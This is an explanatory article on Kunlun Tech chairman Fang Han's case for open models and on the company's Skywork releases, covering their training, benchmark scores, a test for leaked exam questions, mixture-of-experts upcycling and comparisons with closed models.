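# Fang Han's case for open-source large models and Kunlun Tech's Skywork releases

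## Fang Han, Kunlun Tech and the case for open models

Fang Han is chairman and chief executive of Kunlun Tech, a Chinese internet company that owns most of the Opera web browser and trains its own AI models under the name Skywork. In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he announced that Kunlun was opening a set of its models to the public. The company has since released more, including the language model Skywork-13B in 2023 and Skywork-R1V, which reasons about images, in 2025. OpenAI and other leading American laboratories mostly keep their strongest models closed, so outsiders can use them only through the maker's app or a paid interface. People in the AI industry disagree about whether a company gains by giving away models that are so expensive to make. Kunlun is a good test because it is a mid-sized listed company whose chief executive came out of the open-source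 software movement.

### Fang, Zhou and the company

Fang, born in 1974, studied modern physics at the University of Science and Technology of China and worked at the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing before turning to open-source software, according to Zhao (2026), in *昆仑万维CEO方汉押注AI业绩怎样？*. Zhao also calls him the founder of Chinese-language Linux. Linux is a free operating system whose code anyone may read and change. The label needs some care because Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source* credits another technologist, Gong Min, with bringing Linux to China in the summer of 1994, and Fang received his degree only in 1995, according to the financial site Zonebourse. The phrase most naturally means adapting the system to Chinese, and Fang may well have worked on that, but Zhao names no project or date. It seems safe to say only that Fang had firsthand experience with open-source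 software before he joined Kunlun.

Fang joined Kunlun in 2008, the year it was founded. He became general manager, a title Chinese listed companies usually translate as chief executive, on 31 May 2021, and chairman in 2023. He also sat on Opera's board from 2018 to December 2019. Fang did much to turn the company toward AI. Zhao reports that in November 2023, at Fang's strong urging, the board decided to get rid of a new-energy business and stake the company on AI-generated content. Fang has said he chose AI in discussion with Zhou Yahui.

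Zhou founded Kunlun and remains its controlling shareholder. *James Yahui Zhou*, a biography on the website of the browser company Opera, says he was Kunlun's general manager from 2008 to 2011, chaired its board from 2011 to April 2020 and stayed on as a director until May 2021. He led Opera as chairman and chief executive from 2016 and has been its executive chairman since October 2025. Zhao writes that Zhou left Kunlun's board in the change of July 2026, five years after the date Opera gives, so either he rejoined in between or one of the two accounts is wrong. The discrepancy matters less because a controlling shareholder can usually decide who sits on the board, and so Kunlun's open releases have continued with at least Zhou's consent.

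The company has changed what it sells several times. Kunlun Tech's *About Us* begins the company's history with browser games in 2008, followed by mobile games, a stock-market listing in Shenzhen in January 2015, and stakes in Opera, the dating app Grindr and a maker of card games. The same page puts overseas revenue at 92% of the total. DoNews' *昆仑万维*, a running list of headlines on the company, reports the sale of 99% of the card-game business for 750 million yuan in 2026.

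Three businesses now bring in most of Kunlun's revenue. According to the breakdown in Huxiu's *昆仑万维AI业务ARR突破8亿美元 市场迎来估值重估时刻* (2026), Opera, of which Kunlun holds 68.68%, earned 4.38 billion yuan from search and advertising in 2025, the Skywork AI division earned 2.37 billion, and the StarMaker social and singing business earned 1.06 billion. The AI division sells developers access to models and sells AI tools to businesses, but most of its income comes from short dramas, which are serials that people watch on their phones in the apps DramaWave and FreeReels. So Kunlun can give away a language model without giving away most of what its customers pay for.

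### What a developer can release

The developer of a large model can publish or withhold the training data (mainly text, for a language model), the code that passes this data through a network of adjustable numbers, and the weights, which are the values of those numbers after training. Training shifts the numbers a little at a time until the network predicts the data well. Anyone with the weights and a fairly short program to run them has a working model. They can run it on their own machines, adapt it by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), and keep using it even if the developer later stops sharing it.

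Weights alone still leave a lot hidden. A researcher who suspects that a model saw the test questions during training needs the data, or an honest description of it, to check. A rival who wants to rebuild the model from scratch needs the training code too. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, let people study when an ability first appeared, or go back to an earlier stage and train in a different direction. The licence may forbid commercial use or allow it only on conditions, and a startup that doesn't read it could end up building a product on a model it has no right to use commercially.

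In ordinary software, "open source" refers to the source code, which is enough for a programmer to rebuild the program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of the term, published a standard for AI in October 2024. According to a Chinese policy brief, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次” 应借助开源顺势推动AI 普惠化平权化发展* (2025), the standard requires developers to release the complete code for training and running the model, the weights and configuration, and an account of where the training data came from and how they obtained and processed it. The purpose is to let others reproduce the model.

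Few well-known "open-source" models meet all of that. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, said in China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026) that "open weights" is a more accurate name for what is usually called "open source". He didn't mean this as a criticism, because in his view a programmer who opens code shares mainly intellectual effort, while a company that opens weights shares the computing power and electricity it used to make them. That is a fair point about cost, but it doesn't address reproducibility, since people who receive the weights can't check how the maker arrived at them. Chinese writers on the subject know that the term is contested, and *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report on cooperation in the field, notes sharp disagreement even over its definition.

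Fang and Kunlun use "open source" loosely. Their releases are best described as open-weight models, meaning anyone may download the weights, whether or not the data and training code come with them.

### The releases of December 2022

Kunlun dates its first release to 15 December 2022. At a Beijing conference on AI-generated content (AIGC), Fang presented four families of models and announced that they were open source. Open Source For You's *The Whole Set Of AIGC Algorithms And Models Are Now Available* describes them in language close to a press release, so the figures that follow are best read as the company's own.

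SkyPaint produced images from descriptions in Chinese or English. Kunlun built it as a branch of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public, and used 150 million items of bilingual text to make it bilingual. SkyMusic composed music, drew on the catalogue of the StarMaker singing app and scored 92.5% on a measure of chord accuracy, compared with a previous industry best of 64.7%. SkyText continued passages, held conversations and translated between Chinese and English. It was modelled on OpenAI's GPT-3 and had ten billion parameters (another word for weights). Training it took four weeks on 200 graphics processors, and optimising it took two more. SkyCode wrote programs in more than ten languages, including Python, Java and Swift.

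The article calls Kunlun the first company in China to dedicate itself to the open-source AIGC community, and SkyCode the world's first multilingual open-source large model for programming. It also describes SkyPaint as the first multi-language branch of Stable Diffusion and SkyMusic as China's first AI music model of commercial quality. Apart from the chord-accuracy figure for SkyMusic, it supports none of these claims with a comparison to anyone else's work. The claim about Kunlun itself is also too vague to check, because "dedicate itself" gives no criterion for deciding whether an earlier company had done the same.

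The SkyWork account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists three models: SkyPaint, SkyCode and SkyTextTiny, all last updated on 10 January 2023. SkyMusic, which Fang also announced, is missing, and the account has no datasets. The name SkyTextTiny suggests a smaller version of the ten-billion-parameter model from the conference. Kunlun or a partner may have posted more elsewhere, but this account drew little notice, with 18 followers and about two dozen likes for each model.

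Kunlun's later accounts are inconsistent on the same points. In its company profile, Kunlun counts five open-source projects but names only four, including a chatbot that isn't on the magazine's list and leaving out SkyPaint and SkyCode. It is also unclear who built the models. According to the magazine, Kunlun developed a Chinese GPT-3 between late 2020 and April 2021. But in a June 2023 news item, Kunlun Tech (2023) wrote that it began with music in 2020 and expanded only in 2022, when it agreed to work with a company called Singularity AI on language, image and programming models. Singularity AI may have built the early language model, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither states this. If so, three of the four model families Fang presented relied heavily on a partner's work. SkyPaint was also built on Stable Diffusion, which unrelated developers had released, and that reliance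 is fairly good evidence for the argument Fang made that day.

### Fang's argument in three claims

Fang told the conference that Kunlun opened its models because "open source is the soil and important force" behind the growth of an AIGC ecosystem, meaning the developers, tools and businesses that gather around shared models. He added that the company wanted to help the community of open algorithms and models grow, and to make the technology easier to learn and use in other industries.

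Fang's own statements on open versus closed models are otherwise few and hard to find. Much of what is taken to be his position comes from Kunlun announcements that he did not sign. His better-known recent remarks are on other subjects. Zhao (2026), in *昆仑万维两年巨亏31亿 董事长方汉却说“大厂” 走错了路 这是说谁？*, reports his claims that the general-purpose AI agent is a false proposition, that the big technology firms took a wrong turn in pursuing it, and that AI is eroding the value of their platforms.

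The case that Kunlun's record can test comes down to three claims, and Fang's backing for them is uneven.

- **Ecosystem:** open release gives other developers something to build on, and the whole field grows as a result.
- **Catching up:** a company that trails the closed American laboratories can narrow the gap faster by working in the open, on models and methods that others share.
- **Commercial return:** a company can give its weights away and still earn more from doing so than it loses.

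Fang's 2022 remarks include only the ecosystem claim. Catching up is the usual reasoning behind Chinese open releases, but he is not on record as making that argument himself. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, judges that these models seem to have matched or even passed their foreign counterparts in capability and adoption. Kunlun's daily practice is more mixed than its releases suggest. In February 2026 DoNews reported an internal letter that required all staff to program with OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, both of which run on closed American models.

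Fang's closest statement on money is a general one. He has said that competition to become a platform company will be harsher in the age of AI-generated content, and that spending alone will not preserve a technical lead because users are not yet very loyal. He added that how much a company earns is unimportant, but being able to earn is very important. These remarks could support an argument for openness, though Fang did not make it. If a company will lose its lead however much it spends, secrecy protects less than it appears to, and the company gives up less by releasing its model. The Stanford brief finds various strategies for turning the adoption of open-weight models into business and calls their long-term viability uncertain.

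### The "first year of world models"

By the summer of 2026 Fang had taken up a new theme, world models. These predict how an environment will change, especially in response to an action, so a robot could use one to test a movement before making it. On 19 July, at a forum Kunlun held during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Fang declared 2026 the "first year of world models". *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？* (Wei, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI no longer stops at generating content and is starting to understand how the world works.

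Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist and vice-president of Nanjing University, was less certain. He spoke at the same forum about world models for decision-making, where prediction errors and the high cost of learning by trial and error are still unsolved problems. He described his team's work as one of the directions being explored. Wei compares the two speeches and observes that nearly every company defines "world model" to match what it is building.

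Fang does not appear to have discussed open models in his speech. TechWeb's *2026WAIC 昆仑万维董事长兼CEO方汉：2026为“世界模型元年”* (2026) reports three predictions, none of them about releasing models: world models will move into robotics, they will change the games industry before any other, and AI music and video tools will reach the general public. The article discusses open source later, in its account of Matrix-Game 3.5, the world model that Kunlun launched at the forum. According to TechWeb, the series has followed an open-source approach since version 1.0, and a team led by Saining Xie at New York University built Solaris, a multiplayer video world model, on version 2.0. Xing's admiring article, *世界模型迎来「中国引领时刻」，昆仑万维 Matrix-Game 3.5 要迈向真实世界* (2026), ranks Kunlun as more committed to open source than its competitors, but this is Xing's own praise and does not come from Fang.

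So Kunlun was still releasing models while its chairman talked about something else, though it is less clear how much it released this time. TechWeb says that Kunlun opened the "core architecture" of Matrix-Game 3.5 and gives an address for the files. It also reports the size of the training data, more than five million video clips and over 10,000 hours, but doesn't mention a release. Withholding the data would be normal for the field. Xu Huazhe, the founder of a robotics company, told Wei that data is the core asset in robot AI and that almost nobody really opens it. Xu said that a dataset its makers advertise as 10,000 hours may contain only fifty hours when downloaded.

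## What Skywork-13B and Skywork-MoE gave to other developers

In December 2022 Fang called open source the soil of an ecosystem. Ten months later Kunlun's engineers made a sharper argument for it in *Skywork*, the technical report on the language model Skywork-13B (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). They complained that many organisations publish a finished model while "withholding vital information on model reproduction", and hoped for a return to a more collaborative community. Fang is one of thirty listed authors, so these are the team's words and not specifically his.

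Skywork-13B (October 2023) and its successor Skywork-MoE (June 2024) are a fair test of the claim because Kunlun trained both itself. To support it, the releases had to contain something other developers could build on, and someone had to build on it. The first condition is much easier to show than the second.

### How Kunlun trained Skywork-13B

Skywork-13B is a base model, meaning one trained on general text before anyone adapts it to chat or to a task. It has 13 billion parameters. Kunlun trained it for 39 days on 512 Nvidia processors, using 3.2 trillion tokens, the words or parts of words in which developers count text. About half of the tokens were English, 40% Chinese and 8% program code, with a little over 2% in other languages. (Kunlun's public description of the model puts English at 52.2%, which works only if the other languages count as English.)

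The design owed a lot to other people's open work. Kunlun trained two trial models of seven billion parameters each, one using an older GPT design and the other using the design of Meta's open-weight LLaMA. The LLaMA design learned better from the same text, so the team copied most of it, kept LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 entries and added about 33,500 for Chinese. Kunlun had therefore benefited from open models before releasing its own, which supports Fang's general point regardless of how Kunlun's models fared.

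Training had two stages. The first used general text, mostly web pages. Kunlun planned to stop at two trillion tokens, but the model was still improving, so the team added another trillion. The second stage used 130 billion tokens, about a fifth of them from exercises with solutions, from primary school to graduate level. Wei and colleagues kept the stages separate partly to measure how much the exercises raised exam scores.

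The team took a weak early checkpoint, which had seen 500 billion tokens, and trained it on just one billion tokens of exercises. Its score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam in 52 subjects, rose from 28.3 to 50.8, and its score on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, rose from 6.9 to 40.7. But it got worse at predicting ordinary English and Chinese text. A developer can evidently raise exam scores a lot with a little training on exercises, which is a reason to read any table of such scores, including Kunlun's, with caution. The table below gives percentages of correct answers; CMMLU is another Chinese exam, and MMLU is the English exam on which both are modelled.

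| Model | C-Eval | CMMLU | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 36.5 | 36.6 | 54.8 | 28.7 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 58.1 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 52.8 |
| InternLM-20B | 58.8 | – | 62.0 | 52.6 |
| Skywork-13B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 72.1 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 61.3 |

Wei and colleagues left the last row, for Alibaba's Qwen-14B, out of their exam table, although they included the model in two other comparisons in the same report. Without that row, Skywork-13B comes first on three of the four tests. The row appears in the description Skywork posted with the weights on Hugging Face, below a sentence calling Skywork-13B the best model of its size.

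Skywork-13B has a better claim to first place in predicting Chinese text. The team collected Chinese articles and posts published after 1 September 2023, two months after the model's training data ended, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Skywork-13B averaged 9.42, compared with 9.67 for Qwen-14B. It is harder to prepare a model for new articles than for a published exam, so this result deserves more trust than the exam scores, though the lead is small.

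### What came with the weights

Kunlun released the base model on 30 October 2023, along with a version with extra training in mathematics. According to release notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the release also included compressed versions that store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. This cuts the memory needed from 25.9 to 13.6 gigabytes (GB), small enough to fit on one good consumer graphics card, and lowers the C-Eval score by about two points. The licence lets companies use the model commercially without a separate application, subject to limits on harmful use.

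The release also included seven checkpoints, saved after 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.1 trillion tokens. These are probably the most valuable part of the release for researchers, who could not recreate them without paying for the whole training run again. The last checkpoint was saved just before training on exam exercises began, so anyone can compare the model with and without that training.

Kunlun also published SkyPile-150B, a part of its SkyPile collection containing 150 billion tokens of Chinese web text in about 600 GB. To make it, the team stripped menus and other clutter from web pages, removed passages that recurred too often, and kept the pages that a small model classified as good enough for Wikipedia to cite. Wei and colleagues knew of no larger open Chinese collection for training language models.

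SkyPile has more than six trillion tokens in total, so the published part is at most 2.5% of it. Kunlun announces on its project page that it has open-sourced "the model, training data, evaluation data", but the published text contains none of the English, the code or the exercises. Outsiders could not rebuild Skywork-13B from this, but they could learn a lot about how Kunlun built it, because the report gives the data mix, the learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and the reasons for changing course midway. Kunlun therefore released more than the bare weights the team complained about, though the release is not open source in the strict sense.

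Kunlun also held back some models. The release notes promised a chat version and one that handles images, but the copy from May 2025 still listed both as "coming soon". The company also kept a stronger Skywork-13B in-house, trained on two trillion more tokens than the public one, according to a footnote in *Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). *Skywork-MoE* gives Skywork-13B scores of 62.1 on C-Eval and 60.2 on GSM8K, compared with 60.6 and 55.8 in the 2023 report, presumably because the newer scores are for the in-house version. If so, the version outsiders didn't get was somewhat better, mainly at maths.

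### A test for leaked exam questions

Among the things Kunlun gave away was a way to check whether a model has seen an exam in advance. The makers of GSM8K published two sets of problems, one for training and one for testing. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 write a third set in the same style, which no model could have met before. They then measured each model's loss on all three. Loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so familiar text has a low loss. Two differences matter:

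Δ₁ = L(test) − L(new)

Δ₂ = L(test) − L(training)

For a model that was not trained on any of the problems, Δ₁ and Δ₂ should both be close to zero. A clearly negative Δ₁ suggests that the test problems leaked into the training data. A large positive Δ₂ suggests that the developer trained the model on the training problems.

| Model | L(new) | L(test) | L(training) | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
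| LLaMA2-13B | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.72 | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-14B | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.42 | −0.11 | 0.61 |
| Aquila2-34B | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.39 | −0.51 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-13B | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Qwen-14B's losses correspond to giving the right next token a probability of about 66% on the training problems and 36% on the test problems. That gap is hard to explain unless Qwen-14B was trained on the first set or something very like it. Training problems are meant for that use, so this isn't strictly cheating, but it makes Qwen's maths score a poor comparison with LLaMA2's. Aquila2-34B looks worse, because it predicted the actual test problems much better than new problems of the same kind. Wei and colleagues called this only an anomaly worth studying.

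The test has a blind spot, and Skywork-13B sits in it. Its three losses are nearly equal, so it passes. They are also all well below LLaMA2's, which is what one would expect of a model that had practised on a great many similar problems, and Kunlun's second training stage supplied exactly that. The method catches a model that has memorised particular questions and misses one that has had heavy coaching. Small differences may also mean little, since GPT-4 doesn't write quite like the people who wrote GSM8K. (Two rows of the full table, for Baichuan2-7B and LLaMA-13B, agree in every figure, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

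Kunlun put the new problems online on 2 November 2023, which let other developers run the test on their own models. But publishing the problems also lets later models train on them, and they are then no longer new to those models.

### Turning one model into sixteen experts

Skywork-MoE is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Kunlun built it from Skywork-13B by upcycling. Each of the 52 layers in Skywork-13B has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the text before it, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Kunlun made sixteen copies of each layer's feed-forward part to serve as experts, added a small gate to each layer and continued training. For each token, the gate turns its scores for the sixteen experts into probabilities, selects the two experts with the highest and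 blends their outputs in proportion to those probabilities.

The experts start out identical, so at first the gate has nothing to choose between. Wei and colleagues often saw gates that rated all the experts about equally, which reduces the blend to a plain average. Their remedy, gating logit normalisation, rescales the scores z before they become probabilities:

z′ = λ (z − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the scores, σ is their standard deviation, and λ controls how strongly the model favors experts with higher scores. If four experts have scores of 0.10, 0.05, 0 and −0.15, their probabilities without scaling are nearly equal, at 28%, 26%, 25% and 21%. With λ = 1, the value Kunlun used, the probabilities are 50%, 29%, 17% and 3%. In a trial with a model of 2.5 billion parameters, the change lowered the training loss and reduced the number of tokens left unprocessed because their expert was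 full.

A gate can also err the other way and send most tokens to a few favourites. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads, the auxiliary loss, and give it the same weight α in every layer. But the penalty competes with the main task of predicting text. Kunlun let α vary by layer according to d, the share of tokens that the layer was dropping:

α(new) = 0.99 α(old) + 0.01 × min(d/5, 0.01)

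If a layer drops 1% of its tokens, its load-balancing loss weight, α, gradually moves toward 0.002, and if it drops 5% or more, α moves toward the maximum of 0.01. Training can then focus more on prediction in layers that already distribute tokens evenly among their experts.

The part of the report most relevant to open release compares upcycling with training from scratch. The team trained an ordinary 0.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, with a training budget of C. It then trained several eight-expert models, some upcycled from that model's checkpoints and some from scratch. With about two-thirds of C, a model trained from scratch did about as well as one upcycled from an early checkpoint. With 2C, the model trained from scratch beat every upcycled one, apparently because experts that begin as copies never become different enough. As a rule of thumb, Wei and colleagues favor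 upcycling when the budget is much smaller than the original model's, and training from scratch when it is at least twice as large.

When a developer downloads free weights, someone else has already spent C. The rule therefore implies that an open base model helps developers with small budgets most and does little for a company that can outspend its maker. This fits Fang's hope of lowering the barrier to entry fairly well. However, the evidence for the rule is thin, because it comes from one very small model and the choice of learning rate affected the results. It is also unclear whether Kunlun followed its own rule, because the report doesn't give the number of tokens used to train Skywork-MoE.

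### 146 billion parameters or 200 billion

Kunlun announced the release of Skywork-MoE on 3 June 2024. The financial news site Futu relayed the announcement, describing the model as a "200 billion sparse large model", but the technical report gives its size as 146 billion parameters. The layer sizes in the report confirm the lower figure. Each expert has about 170 million parameters per layer, so sixteen experts in 52 layers come to 141.3 billion. The attention parts add 4.4 billion and the vocabulary tables 0.6 billion, for a total of about 146 billion.

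The larger figure probably comes from multiplying 16 experts by 13 billion, which gives 208 billion. That counts the attention parts and the vocabulary 16 times, although the experts share them. The name of Mixtral 8x22B, a French competitor, similarly suggests 176 billion parameters (8 times 22 billion), but the model has 141 billion. Marketing may also have contributed, since Kunlun Tech had already described its 2023 chat model as "200-billion-level".

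According to the announcement, Skywork-MoE was also the first open model of its class to run on a single server of Nvidia 4090 consumer graphics cards. Each card has 24 GB of memory, so a server with eight has 192 GB. The model fits only if its weights are compressed. At 16 bits per parameter they take up 292 GB, but at 8 bits they take up 146 GB, which leaves 46 GB for the text in progress and other working data. The model uses about 22 billion of its parameters, or 15%, for each token. This saves computing time but not memory, because the model may use any of the other experts for the next token.

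The claim to be "first" is more doubtful, because by the same arithmetic Mixtral 8x22B, which Wei and colleagues included in their comparisons, also fits on that server. DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion parameters, does not fit. This was Skywork-MoE's real advantage over DeepSeek-V2, which gave better answers for about the same computation per token. DeepSeek-V2 scored 78.5 on MMLU to Skywork-MoE's 77.4, and 43.6 to 31.9 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Wei and colleagues conceded that their model trailed DeepSeek-V2, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama3-70B. A Chinese developer's blog post, *【中国开源生态再添一员】天工AI开源自家的Skywork*, nevertheless described Skywork-MoE as equal to or better than DeepSeek-V2 and Mixtral 8x22B.

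### Who built on them

The best-documented model built on Skywork-13B is Kunlun's own Skywork-MoE, which was made from the in-house version of Skywork-13B. Evidence of outside use is weaker. By April 2025, the Skywork-13B project on GitHub had 1,287 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 113 forks, which are copies people make to change the code or just to keep it. On Hugging Face, the base model had 304 downloads in a month, or about 3,600 a year at that rate, according to a copy of its page from February 2025, some sixteen months after release. For comparison, People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites a government count of more than ten billion downloads for all Chinese open models. These download counts are rough, since one automated system can download a model many times and Skywork-13B is also available on two Chinese sites.

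Other companies made Skywork-13B easier to run. Huawei's toolkit for its Ascend AI chips supports it, and so does Xinference, a program for running models on one's own machines (*Skywork*). *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) cites Skywork-MoE, so researchers noticed the work. Neither the software support nor the citation shows that anyone built a product or a new model from Skywork's releases.

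Alibaba's Qwen has had more success with other developers. Developers in Singapore built Sea-Lion v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen, and a People's Daily article presents this as a leading example of Chinese open models being used abroad. The article names half a dozen Chinese developers but not Kunlun. This isn't very surprising, since a developer needs only one base model and Qwen-14B was already ahead of Skywork-13B on all four exams in 2023.

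Kunlun may have had more influence with smaller releases. Its Skywork-Reward series consists of reward models, which score other models' answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Kunlun also published preference data for training reward models, made up of examples of which answer to prefer. In a March 2026 copy of Skywork's page, which lists 81 models and 13 datasets, the second edition of this data had 724 monthly downloads, the most of any dataset shown. Developers can use this data, like SkyPile-150B, to improve whatever model they already use, so its usefulness doesn't depend on Skywork's models outperforming Qwen. The number of teams that trained on each dataset would be the best evidence of its influence, but it can't be determined from download counts.

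By then Kunlun was also using the word "ecosystem" differently. In a March 2026 speech, Zhou Yahui presented the company's "3+1" ecosystem of three content platforms and one AI agent, all Kunlun's own and running on four of its large models (Li, 2026, *2026中关村论坛*). Fang predicted at the same event that a billion creators might one day use AI models to make content for seven billion people. Those creators sound like customers for finished tools, whereas in 2022 he had spoken of a community that develops the algorithms and models itself.

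## Skywork-o1, Skywork-R1V and catching up with closed labs

Kunlun built its next open releases by further training open models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the InternVL project, rather than its own Skywork-13B or Skywork-MoE. These releases can therefore be used to test whether openness helps a follower catch up with the closed American laboratories, and which developers' open models provide that help.

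Kunlun's engineers, unlike Fang, are on record arguing that open models are catching up with closed ones. *Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei et al., April 2025) claimed "significant progress in closing the performance gap" with Google's and OpenAI's closed models. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (July 2025) explained how openness contributes. DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1 had given other developers good examples of step-by-step reasoning in text, which narrowed the gap for language models. The gap was still much wider for models that also take in images, partly because good training data for them is scarce. Fang is not a listed author of the reports on R1V, R1V2 or Skywork-OR1. Zhou Yahui is the last author of all three.

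### Skywork-o1 and the scoring of steps

In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Kunlun followed on 27 November with Skywork-o1, which TMTPost's *Kunlun Tech Launches Skywork o1, a Sophisticated AI Model* (2024) called the first Chinese model of its kind. Only one of its three versions, the eight-billion-parameter Skywork o1 Open, came with its weights. According to a launch article that 扬帆创投 reposted from another Chinese site, the more capable versions, Lite and Preview, were available only on Kunlun's own service, to users who applied for a trial.

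Kunlun made o1 Open from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It also released two process reward models, which score each step of an answer, and it made those from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. The scores have two uses. During training they reward good intermediate steps, and afterwards they help to choose among finished answers. In Kunlun's tests the chat model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the reward model gave every solution the average of its step scores:

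score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The solution with the highest average step score became the answer. If one solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and another's score 0.8 each, the averages are 0.70 and 0.80, so the second solution, which has no weak step, wins.

In the description Skywork posted with the models, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 36.9 over seven maths tests and o1 Open averaged 58.9, so Kunlun's training made a large difference to a weak starting model. But Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.5. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1 Open's score to 62.9, and using Kunlun's larger reward model to choose the answer instead raised it to 67.3.

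The launch article said that this seven-billion-parameter reward model came close to or beat an Alibaba model ten times its size on most tests. That is true when both choose among o1 Open's answers (67.3 to 68.6 on average). When they choose among Llama's answers, Alibaba's model scores higher on all seven tests and averages 56.5 to Kunlun's 50.2. Perhaps Kunlun's reward model had learned to judge answers written in the style of Kunlun's own chat model. Step scoring also made o1 Open slightly worse on HumanEval, a programming test. None of these tables includes OpenAI's o1, which Kunlun had set out to match, so they don't show how close it came.

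### Joining a vision encoder to DeepSeek's model

In March 2025, Kunlun released Skywork-R1V, a 38-billion-parameter model that reasons in text about images, such as charts and geometry problems. *Skywork R1V* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small network called the connector converts those numbers into a form a language model can process alongside words, and the language model does the reasoning. The language model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on the outputs of R1.

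Connecting a reasoning model directly to an encoder would have required a huge set of image questions with written-out reasoning, which was too expensive to collect. Kunlun instead trained the connector with a stand-in, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek's model but no special training in reasoning, so existing image data was good enough. The team kept the encoder and language model fixed and trained the connector on two million examples, then on 200,000 selected with GPT-4, and finally on 40,000 with reasoning steps. The resulting model scored 64.0 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images.

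The team then replaced the stand-in with DeepSeek's model. Without further training, the score fell only to 60.2. The connector still worked, presumably because both language models were built from the same Qwen model and represent text in similar ways.

The team continued to train only the connector. A pass over the full dataset brought the score to 62.5, and four rounds of fine-tuning on selected examples then raised it to 65.6. The score passed the stand-in's 64.0 in the second of these rounds. A reward model had graded every example from 0 to 5, and the team raised the minimum grade for inclusion from 2 in the first round to 5 in the last. Each round also included the questions that the previous version had got wrong.

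The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Kunlun used DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to a question, and a fixed rule rewards correct answers in the right format. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage A, which compares its reward r with the rest of the group:

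A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The method requires a known final answer but no worked solution to imitate. It raised R1V's score from 65.6 to 69.0, the largest gain of any stage after the swap.

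Reasoning models often write far too much about easy questions. Kunlun dealt with this in the training data, which R1V itself wrote under a repetition penalty P. A higher penalty discourages the model from reusing words and so shortens its reasoning. The team set it for each question:

P = min[2, exp(α(1 − S))]

S is a weighted average of three scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how clear the image is and whether the question needs it, the second measures how well written and how difficult the text is, and the third measures how closely the image and text have to be combined. A demanding question with S = 1 has P = 1, which means no penalty. If α is 1, a moderately demanding question with S = 0.5 has P = 1.65, and the easiest questions reach the cap of 2.

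GPT-4o supplied nearly all of these ratings. It also checked R1V's answers and, when one was wrong, rewrote the reasoning to reach the right result. Kunlun then compared R1V with GPT-4o, which it had used to prepare R1V's training data.

### Kunlun's scores beside the closed models

R1V scored 94.0 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and 72.0 on AIME 2024, an American school competition. These impressive scores are in effect DeepSeek's, because the problems contain no images for the connector to process and Kunlun never changed the language model's weights. Peng and colleagues compared them with an older Alibaba model's 90.6 and 50.0, and did not include DeepSeek's unmodified model in the comparison.

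The image tests are a better measure of Kunlun's own work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and MathVista covers maths problems based on images.

| Model | Access | MMMU | MathVista | AIME 2024 | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-R1V | open-weight | 69.0 | 67.5 | 72.0 | Peng and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | closed | 69.1 | – | – | Peng and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 66.4 | 65.3 | – | Peng and colleagues |
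| Skywork-R1V | open-weight | 68.0 | 67.0 | 72.0 | Chris and colleagues |
| Skywork-R1V2 | open-weight | 73.6 | 74.0 | 78.9 | Chris and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 70.4 | 67.7 | – | Chris and colleagues |
| Gemini 2 Flash | closed | 70.7 | 73.1 | – | Chris and colleagues |
| OpenAI o1 | closed | – | – | 74.3 | Chris and colleagues |
| OpenAI o4-mini | closed | 81.6 | 84.3 | 93.4 | Chris and colleagues |
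| Skywork-R1V3 | open-weight | 76.0 | 77.1 | – | *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 75.0 | 66.8 | – | *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* |
| GPT-4o | closed | 70.7 | 62.9 | – | *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* |

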